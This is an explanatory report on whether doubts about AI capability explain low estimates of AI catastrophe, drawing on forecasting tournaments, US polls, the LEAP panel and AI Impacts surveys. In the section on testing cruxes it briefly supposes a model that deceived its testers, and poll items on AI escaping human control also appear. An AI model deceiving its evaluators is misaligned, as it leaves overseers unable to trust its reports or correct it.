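# How beliefs about AI capability relate to estimates of catastrophic risk in surveys and forecasting tournaments

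## How a belief about AI capability can enter a risk estimate

For more than a decade, researchers have asked artificial intelligence (AI) specialists, forecasters and the general public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Other studies ask about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) mentions survey responses ranging from 0% to 100%. One common explanation of the low estimates is that the people who give them think AI will never become very capable, or will take a long time to do so. On this account, they would worry as much as anyone else if they came to expect powerful AI soon.

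Public argument gives the explanation some support. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Ten speakers argued that existential risk is low because there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than humans in nearly every field. Other optimists gave reasons that are compatible with expecting AI to become extremely capable. Eight said the danger lies in human misuse of AI and denied that AI would act on its own, five said that designed systems lack the evolved drives that make humans seek dominance, and four said that people can oversee AI and switch it off. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Rob Bensinger suspects that machine learning researchers' inaction comes less from confidence that human-level AI is far off than from a tacit sense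 that things go well by default.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing two kinds of forecaster. A superforecaster is a generalist who has forecast short-range questions accurately in the past. A domain expert is a participant whom the organizers chose for knowledge of a subject such as AI, regardless of forecasting record. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that brought the two together. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that their average estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. A smaller project followed in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that its "concerned" group ended at 20% for existential catastrophe and its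 "skeptical" group at 0.12%. These groups don't match the two kinds of forecaster exactly, since nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The concerned experts were also not a random sample of people who know about AI, because they were referred by the project's funder and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common.

### Four beliefs about capability

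"Doubt about AI capability" can mean at least four things, and a person may hold one of them without the others.

Someone may doubt that AI will ever reach a given milestone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. A person who accepts this would not expect superintelligence by any date. A weaker doubt concerns only present methods. In an episode summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that current systems are not on track to general intelligence, which leaves open whether another technique would achieve it.

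Doubt about AI capability may instead concern timing. The usual measure is a timeline, the year by which a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached a stated milestone. Timelines depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, two descriptions of very advanced AI produced median dates more than 69 years apart. A respondent may therefore give a late date for one milestone and an early date for another that sounds similar. A timeline also doesn't show how widely a person's probabilities are spread across years, so two people with a timeline of 2060 can differ greatly on the chance of reaching the milestone by 2035.

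A risk estimate can also depend on beliefs about how far beyond human level AI will go, and how fast. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, treated this separately from the date of human-level AI in a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, how soon superintelligence would follow, and what risks the experts saw. According to McAleese's summary in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2040, then a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of it and a 75% chance within thirty. On those numbers, the wait between the two milestones could be longer than the wait for the first. In the 2023 project, both groups put the chance of "powerful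 AI" by 2100 at about 90%, where powerful AI means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but they disagreed about how long AI would take to move far beyond humans in all relevant domains.

Finally, people disagree about whether AI that does well on tests will also have power in the world. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. In their newsletter, he and Kapoor add that AI's benefits and risks both come with deployment, which can move only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They think readers who warmed to this view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough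 the next day would be just as weak a reason to reject it. Some of the 2023 skeptics had the related view that an AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

Someone who holds this last belief could watch AI systems pass every test and still keep a low estimate of risk. This person would seem to expect highly capable AI in a survey that asks about test performance, but not in one that asks when AI will transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also base their case for safety mainly on control. They think people can keep AI systems in check without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Because this is a claim about what humans can do, they could still hold it after greatly revising their view of what AI can do.

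### The arithmetic

A probability in this literature is a degree of confidence, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. With these two notions, any estimate of AI risk splits into a part that runs through a capability milestone and a part that does not:

P(C by T) = P(A by T) × P(C given A) + P(not A by T) × P(C given not A)

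Here C is a catastrophe caused by AI, A is the milestone, and T is the end date in the question. P(C by T) is the respondent's reported chance that AI causes a catastrophe by, say, 2100. The capability belief enters through P(A by T), the chance that AI reaches the milestone by that date. P(C given A) is the chance of catastrophe by T if AI reaches the milestone by T. P(not A by T) is 1 minus P(A by T), and P(C given not A) is the chance of catastrophe by T if AI does not reach the milestone by then.

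The identity holds for any choice of A, by the definition of conditional probability, but the choice affects how much each term contributes to the total. If A is a modest milestone, catastrophe without it is hard to imagine and the second term is close to zero. If A is superintelligence, the second term may be substantial, because weaker systems could still do great harm. Three of the podcast speakers in the study by Koçak and colleagues feared that AI would make destructive technology cheaper and easier for malevolent people to use. Someone with that fear could rule out superintelligence and still report a high risk.

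A person who doubts that AI will reach a capability milestone can still give a higher estimate of catastrophic risk than a person who expects it to. In an invented example, Anna gives the milestone a 30% chance by 2100 and thinks catastrophe would have a 20% chance if it arrived. Ben gives the milestone a 90% chance, but catastrophe only a 2% chance if it arrives. If both rule out catastrophe without the milestone, Anna's overall risk estimate is 6% and Ben's is 1.8%.

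| | P(A by T) | P(C given A) | Risk estimate | Risk estimate if P(A by T) were 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6% | 18% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Anna is more doubtful than Ben about AI capability, but her risk estimate of 6% is more than three times his. If she adopted his view of capability, the gap between their estimates would grow from about 4 percentage points to about 16. If he adopted hers, his estimate would drop to 0.6% while hers stayed at 6%. In both cases, her estimate would be ten times his.

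In other hypothetical cases, the common explanation is right, and beliefs about capability account for the whole difference between two people's risk estimates. If both give catastrophe a 10% chance once the milestone arrives, but one gives the milestone a 90% chance of arriving and the other gives it 10%, their risk estimates are 9% and 1%.

If the second term is zero, a person who is 90% confident of the milestone will give an estimate only a tenth lower than someone who is certain of it and otherwise agrees. Doubt of that size can't produce a hundredfold difference. This limit applies to the 2023 skeptics' doubt about powerful AI, but doubt about AI far beyond human level could still explain the difference.

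A second caution is that the same estimate can reflect different amounts of evidence. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three other sides might have one. Your confidence that a star will come up could reasonably be 1 in 6, while the chance that a star is at least possible is 4 in 6. On this view, uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness. An estimate of 1% might then reflect good evidence that AI is safe or only a shortage of evidence that it is dangerous, and the identity does not distinguish between the two. A commenter on Bensinger's essay doubts that most machine learning researchers have any settled probability of extinction in mind when they write down a number.

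### Three links between timelines and risk

Suppose that people with later timelines do report lower risk. There are three quite different reasons why this might be so.

The simplest way is through the question's deadline. Suppose someone is sure that the milestone will arrive in 2120 and gives a 50% chance of catastrophe soon afterward. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, this person should answer 0% when asked about AI catastrophe by 2100 and 50% when asked about the same catastrophe with no deadline, even though their view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed. Expecting the milestone shortly before the deadline has a milder version of this effect, because it leaves little time for a catastrophe to happen. The link between expected arrival dates and risk estimates should therefore be strong in questions about 2030 or 2050 and weaker in questions about 2100. It should disappear in questions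 with no deadline, except among people who think the milestone will never arrive.

Timelines can also matter because late arrival leaves more time to prepare. In the identity, P(C given A) then depends on the date of A. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk would be 40% for arrival in 2032 and 20% for arrival in 2052. He calls the figures very uncertain. The constant rate is also a guess, because returns to research might diminish, or the work might become more useful as researchers learn which techniques the first superintelligence will use.

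Even the direction is open to argument. McAleese notes that delay could leave the world with an abundance of cheap computing hardware, so that many more groups could build a superintelligence, some of them too poor to pay for a safety team. War or worsening relations between major powers could make cooperation on AI harder in the meantime. A person who weighs these things heavily might think a late arrival no safer than an early one. (Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. That affects total existential risk, and a question about AI risk alone leaves it out.)

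The remaining possibility is that timelines don't affect the risk estimate and something else shapes both. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, got this idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and doubted that efforts to limit it would work were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. This seemed backwards to him because people who expect the worst have more reason to consider other remedies. He guessed that the experts started from a general level of pessimism and answered each specific question to match. AI researchers might do the same when asked when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive, how abruptly AI will advance after that, how hard it is to teach a machine values, and how likely extinction is.

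As a check, Heninger proposed asking many questions that all relate to doom but have no obvious connection with one another. Correlated answers across the whole set would suggest a general mood. He had no good evidence either way. He compared a few pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, including the chance of extinction through loss of control and the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and they did not look correlated. He was unsure whether this meant the respondents reasoned about each question separately or had no model at all.

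Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in a comment on Heninger's essay that timelines and risk ought to be correlated. Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so a careful reasoner would connect them with danger. The objection is sound for these two answers, so a correlation between them can't establish that a common mood shaped both. Heninger's check includes a wider set of questions for that reason.

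Distrust of abstract argument, like mood, could be a common cause of beliefs about AI capability and risk. The arguments for early superintelligence and for catastrophe both rely on long chains of reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, so a person who gives such reasoning little weight will tend to reject both. The Forecasting Research Institute found a difference of this kind between its two groups in 2023. The skeptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which could lead them to give later timelines and lower risk estimates even if neither belief influenced the other.

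### Telling a crux from a proxy

A capability belief is a crux if it affects the risk estimate through the deadline or through preparation time. Resolving a crux would change a person's risk estimate or narrow the gap between two people's estimates. If the belief accompanies the estimate only because both follow from something else, it is a proxy. Koçak and colleagues make a similar distinction between "root" disagreements, which stand on their own, and "derivative" ones, which would disappear if their root were resolved. They compare two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. One root disagreement between them is whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four other disagreements derive from it. Whether the world could recover from a catastrophic failure is a separate root. For this pair, then, the pace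 of capability growth matters more than any ceiling on it. The analysis covers only what the two men said in interviews, which may differ from what led them to their opinions. Survey answers and forecasts can be used to test the role of capability beliefs more directly, in four ways.

Testing whether capability beliefs and risk estimates correlate across people requires only a survey that asks the same respondents about both. If doubt about capability is the main source of low risk estimates, people with later timelines should report lower risk. Finding this pattern would be weak evidence, because it would also appear if capability beliefs were only a proxy for something else that affects risk estimates. A null result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If people who expect the milestone sooner also tend to think catastrophe is less likely once it is reached, that difference could cancel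 or reverse a real effect of capability beliefs. And where nearly everyone expects the milestone well before the deadline, capability beliefs vary too little to explain much of the difference in risk estimates.

To test whether the correlation between timelines and risk estimates survives when other differences are held fixed, researchers can compare people who agree about, say, whether AI can be controlled, and check whether timelines still predict risk estimates among them. This requires a survey that asks about each objection to AI risk separately. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had AI experts rate separate statements, including that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Researchers can hold fixed only what they have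 measured, so an unmeasured difference in outlook may still explain both people's timelines and their risk estimates. Some people may also believe that AI will be controllable because they think there are decades left to work on it, and holding their view of control fixed would then remove part of the effect being studied.

Following the same people over time, or giving them new information, can show whether their risk estimates change when their capability beliefs do. It also controls for many differences between people, such as temperament and training. If someone's timeline shortens by ten years and their risk estimate doesn't change, the longer timeline was probably not keeping the estimate low. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict this of themselves when they write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their views. If both beliefs change, the result is harder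 to interpret. A report that a new model is more capable than expected, and that it deceived its testers, could shorten a timeline and raise a risk estimate for separate reasons.

**Do estimates converge once everyone assumes the same capability?** Forecasters can be asked to estimate risk on the assumption that AI has reached a stated milestone. Their answers are estimates of P(C given A), which exclude their doubt about A. Anna and Ben would answer 20% and 2%, further apart than before, while the pair who differed only about capability would both answer 10%. This test comes closest of the four to testing the claim, but it depends on how specific the assumption is. If it names a milestone without a date, a forecaster who expects it in 2030 and one who expects it in 2090 will picture worlds with very different amounts of preparation. If it specifies only human-level performance, forecasters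 may still disagree about how much further AI will go, and this difference in capability beliefs will be mistaken for a difference about danger.

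## Public polls: expected AI progress and fear of catastrophe

Since 2025, American pollsters have run several surveys that ask the same people about AI progress and catastrophe. They mostly publish the share of people who gave each answer. They rarely publish tables that compare beliefs about AI capability with fear of catastrophe, so their results can suggest a link between the two but seldom measure it.

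### Questions about pace and capability

Pollsters often ask whether AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of US adults surveyed in February said it was, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same share saying "too quickly", 64%, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. A quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

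These answers are weak evidence of what respondents believe about AI capability, because "too quickly" compares the pace of AI with the pace a respondent would like. People who expect superintelligence in three years can give this answer, and so can people who wish chatbots didn't exist but think they will never do much more than they do now.

Asking whether AI is developing faster than people expected comes a little closer to measuring how much progress they expect. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports that 51% of respondents in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll said it was. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a slight majority saying so in March. But people who had expected almost nothing from AI could give the same answer as people who had expected a great deal, and the two groups would still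 disagree about what comes next.

The word "skeptical" is also an unreliable guide to how capable people think AI is. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April how they felt about advances in AI, 38% chose "skeptical" among their answers. People who choose it may doubt that the technology works, or they may distrust the people who sell it. Gallup (2026) describes young adults as more skeptical than before about AI's overall impact, businesses' use of it and its effect on jobs. Someone could dislike all three and still think AI very capable. In the YouGov poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose both "skeptical" (45% against 30%) and "scared" (31% against 24%).

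In the same poll, YouGov asked how likely it is that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already is, 20% said very likely and 24% said somewhat likely, a total of 54%. Another 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were not sure. The question had no date, so the answers don't show when people expect this to happen.

YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at a range of tasks, now and in ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 22 abilities. For creating software, 34% thought AI was better than professionals now, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. The share rose from 26% to 28% for scientific research and from 22% to 31% for diagnosing medical conditions, but fell from 47% to 45% for translation. As a group, respondents expected ten years of AI development to change rather little, even though most thought AI had overtaken human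 intelligence or eventually would.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports very different expectations from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative study by the Sentience Institute. In 2023, respondents' median estimate was two years until artificial general intelligence and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many specialists use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents were partly reacting to the words. The medians also exclude everyone who answered "never", the respondents who matter most for testing whether people who doubt AI's capabilities worry less.

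### Questions about catastrophe

The share of Americans who appear to fear an AI catastrophe ranges from about a sixth to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found in September that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a lower figure from another poll. In April, YouGov found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

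Questions about likelihood tend to produce lower percentages. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The percentage is lower still when respondents choose among several dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. Some of the spread probably reflects changing opinion, since these polls span more than a year, but the two 2026 figures of 27% and 45% are only two months apart.

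A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objects that the word "concerned" in YouGov's question is ambiguous. Some people may report concern that already takes account of how probable they think extinction is, while others may report how terrible it would be. A person who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance could honestly answer "very concerned" on the second reading.

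Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. In YouGov's 2023 polling, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when the question mentioned no cause. Concern was higher for several specific causes, including AI. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it.

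A respondent who expects a catastrophe may be thinking of people misusing AI, which someone can fear without expecting AI to become very capable. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents harming it on their own.

### Why separate totals can't show the link

If 60% of the public expects slow AI progress and 60% fears a catastrophe, the share who hold both views could be as low as 20%. The two percentages also don't show that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about something other than AI capability.

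In a group of 100 such people, 60 would expect slow progress and 60 would fear catastrophe. Only 40 would not expect slow progress, so at least 20 of those who fear catastrophe must also expect slow progress. At most, all 60 do. The overlap can therefore be anything from 20% to 60% of the group. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of a sample give two answers, the share giving both is at least *a* + *b* − 100%, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

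At the minimum overlap of 20%, only a third of the people who expect slow progress fear catastrophe, while everyone else in the sample does. That would be a very strong version of the common explanation. At the maximum of 60%, everyone who expects slow progress fears catastrophe and nobody else does. At 36%, fear is equally common in both groups, so the two beliefs are unrelated. The published totals would be the same in all three cases.

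This problem is especially severe in the April YouGov poll. The 45% who were concerned about extinction could all be among the 54% who said AI is or will probably become more intelligent than people, or all among the 46% who thought this unlikely or were unsure. YouGov's published breakdowns are by characteristics such as age, education, party and income, so they don't show how many of the concerned respondents were in each group.

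Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025. In the poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. These shares add up to 114%, so if every respondent rated both statements, at least 14% thought both were likely. That is at least 23% of the people who thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. Sampling error could lower these minimums by several points, but some people evidently doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence and still fear that it will destroy humanity.

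It is less clear how much respondents meant by agreeing that AI would never surpass human intelligence. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% must have accepted both statements. The two are compatible, since a system less intelligent than humans might still escape their control, but it seems more likely that many people judged each statement separately. Others may have seen them as alternative scenarios and thought each "somewhat likely".

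Jain's article reports the overlap between a different pair of answers. Only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without listing AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly a third of the voters who listed AI thought extinction likely, against 27% of the whole sample. Allowing for rounding, the two answers are close to unrelated.

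| Poll | First answer | Second answer | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% expect slow progress | 60% fear catastrophe | 20% to 60% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 27% think AI unlikely to become more intelligent than people | 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race | 0% to 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 61% think AI will probably never surpass human intelligence | 53% think AI will probably destroy humanity | 14% to 53% |
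| Jain, mid-2026 | 6% rank AI as a top-two issue | 27% think extinction from AI likely | 0% to 6% (actual: about 2%) |

### Hints from subgroups and trends

Without a table that directly relates the two beliefs, one can compare groups that probably differ in their beliefs about AI capability, such as people who know more or less about AI. MarketingProfs reports that in a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. If knowing about AI leads people to expect more from it, this difference fits the common explanation.

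Age may account for some of that difference. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over. In 2023, YouGov had found that the younger group was also twice as likely to be at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. Young people might therefore claim more knowledge and worry more without one causing the other. Having worked in the technology industry seems to make little difference. When YouGov asked about the danger of a technology, not necessarily AI, ending the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults.

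Political differences are harder to explain by beliefs about AI capability. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups had lived through the same three years of AI progress. Perhaps liberals noticed more of it or revised their expectations further. It seems at least as plausible that they came to distrust the companies and the government in charge of AI, which would make them more afraid regardless of how capable they thought it was.

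The parties also agree more about pace than about risk. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This comparison calls for some caution because AP-NORC's poll later that month found a wider partisan gap on pace, 76% against 54%.

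Between 2024 and April 2026, more people seem to have become worried about extinction without more people deciding that AI would ever overtake humans. YouGov (2024) found that 44% of Americans thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people and 14% thought it already was. In April 2026, the figures were 44% and 10%. The four-point drop in the combined share is within sampling error. Concern about extinction rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026, an increase that is probably real.

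This counts against one version of the common explanation, that people don't worry because they think AI will never get that far. It doesn't rule out an effect of timing. Many people who already expected AI to overtake humans may have come to expect it sooner, but YouGov didn't ask when, so its results would not show that change.

### The public sample of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Pollsters rarely ask for dates and probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute does in its continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same forecasting questions, so the public's expectations of progress and harm can be compared with those of people who follow AI closely.

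The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May. Panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by a benchmark from the research group METR. The public's median answer was 2037 and the experts' was 2030.

The two groups almost agreed about the near term: the public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the experts expected 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, passing the public's year-end figure. The public's forecasts imply that task length would double between April and the end of 2026, but then double only about every seven years to reach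 eight hours in 2037. Few respondents can have expected such a sudden slowdown. They probably answered the two questions separately, and "2037" may have meant "quite a while from now".

The public also expected AI to matter less than experts did. Panelists rated its likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average expectation was 7.25, barely higher than nine months before, and the experts' was 8.06.

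The public was more doubtful than experts about AI's capability but clearly less optimistic about its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt about capability produced optimism. Among the public, 42.0% expected the effect to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. On difficult decisions, 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at them and 39% thought it would make them worse, while 58.3% of experts expected an improvement.

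In the ninth wave, in May and June, by contrast, the public expected slower progress than the experts and also gave a lower estimate of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the public saw a 35% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts saw a 62% chance. Such an event is far smaller than a catastrophe as the forecasting tournaments define it, and one bad failure in a power grid might qualify. The panelists also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but the Institute's summary gives those numbers only for the experts.

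The two waves are compatible, because someone who expects AI to advance slowly can expect fewer large accidents from it, and also fewer cures and discoveries to make up for lost jobs and damaged relationships. Superforecasters, who expected faster progress, fit the same pattern. Of the three groups, they had the earliest median date for the eight-hour tasks (2028), the highest probability of a major harm event (70%) and the largest share expecting a positive effect on the country (69.8%). Expecting more from AI seems to go with expecting both more harm and more benefit, at least across these three groups.

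Three averages can't establish much, however. The groups differ in their training, their familiarity with AI and how they tend to use probabilities, and any of these could explain the order. The averages also don't show whether members of the public who answered 2045 gave lower risks than those who answered 2029. General attitude is a poor substitute for a risk estimate, because a poll respondent who expects AI to be bad for the country may be thinking of unemployment rather than catastrophe.

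### Five percent or one in 15 million

A survey could ask members of the public for an AI timeline and a probability of catastrophe, then report the correlation. That correlation can be trusted only if the probabilities are meaningful, and an experiment in the existential risk survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 gives reason to doubt that they are.

The Institute asked members of the public to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some familiar rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

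The form of the answer and the presence of examples changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which had the larger effect. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" on a percentage scale may write 5 or 1, because these look like small numbers and a decimal such as 0.00001 doesn't come to mind. The examples remind people how small probabilities can be, but they may also pull answers down toward the odds of a lightning strike. Most people probably had no settled number and built one from whatever the question supplied, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as the public's true belief.

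If the change of format had divided everyone's answer by 750,000, a correlation based on rank order would not change, because people's answers would stay in the same order. The format distorts the correlation because people respond to it differently. A statistician who already thinks in small fractions might give similar answers to both versions, while someone else with the same opinion goes from 5% to one in many millions.

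Differences of this kind act as noise, and noise weakens correlations. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real and stable differences between them. Suppose that timelines and risk beliefs truly correlate at 0.5, that the timeline question has a reliability of 0.8 and that the risk question has one of only 0.2. The survey would then find 0.5 × √0.16, which is 0.2. A researcher might conclude that capability beliefs hardly matter, when the real problem was that the risk question measured so little. (The numbers are invented. The experiment's two medians do not reveal the reliability of either format.)

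Noise of this sort can hide a link, but shared habits of answering can also create one. Suppose a survey asks for the percentage chance of human-level AI by 2050 and of extinction by 2100. People uncomfortable with extreme numbers will give middling answers to both, and people at ease with small numbers may give low answers to both. This produces a positive correlation unrelated to their views on AI. Asking for a year in the capability question would reduce this problem, though a general tendency to agree with dramatic statements might still affect both answers.

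The choice of scale for risk also affects the correlation. If three respondents put the risk at 10%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, the second and third answers are almost identical in percentage points and the first is far away. On a logarithmic scale, which counts factors of ten, the three are evenly spaced. An ordinary correlation computed from percentages therefore depends mostly on the people who give large numbers. If it is computed from logarithms, the gap between the second and third respondents counts as much as the gap between the first and second, even though the second and third both regard the danger as negligible.

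Choosing from a list of ranges is easier than writing in a number, but the ranges may influence the answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard chose among such ranges. Their median answer for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who wrote in their own numbers for a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper mentions the different response formats as one possible reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. With so many differences, it's not possible to tell from the gap how much the audience's beliefs about AI capability contributed.

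A better survey of the public would ask each respondent when they expect AI to reach a given capability, then ask them to estimate the risk of catastrophe in both formats. If people who expected the capability sooner gave higher risk estimates in both formats, the question format would be unlikely to explain the link.

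## The AI Impacts surveys: shorter timelines and a steady median risk

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks the same people for an AI timeline and a probability of disaster, which pollsters seldom do. It asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Those who answered in 2023 expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those who answered in 2022, but the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. This is only limited evidence against the idea that long timelines keep risk estimates low, because AI Impacts had told researchers to assume, when they gave that probability, that human-level AI will exist. Their estimates therefore leave out any doubt about whether it will arrive.

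### Respondents and questions

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the two later surveys and compare them with the first in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article of October 2025. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 they added four more publication venues, wrote to every author whose address they could find, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

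A low response rate matters most if worried researchers are more likely to respond. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face speculates that such surveys attract junior people and people who want their views heard. The organizers tried to limit this bias by paying 2023 respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, adds that among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%, a figure that can't have come from enthusiasts for the subject.

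AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so a researcher who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that society will take up AI slowly could still give an early date.

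Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs and then averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's timeline. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. Using a gamma curve obscures doubt about capability, because the curve always climbs to 100% eventually. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive therefore looks like someone who expects a very long delay. In 2023 the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years.

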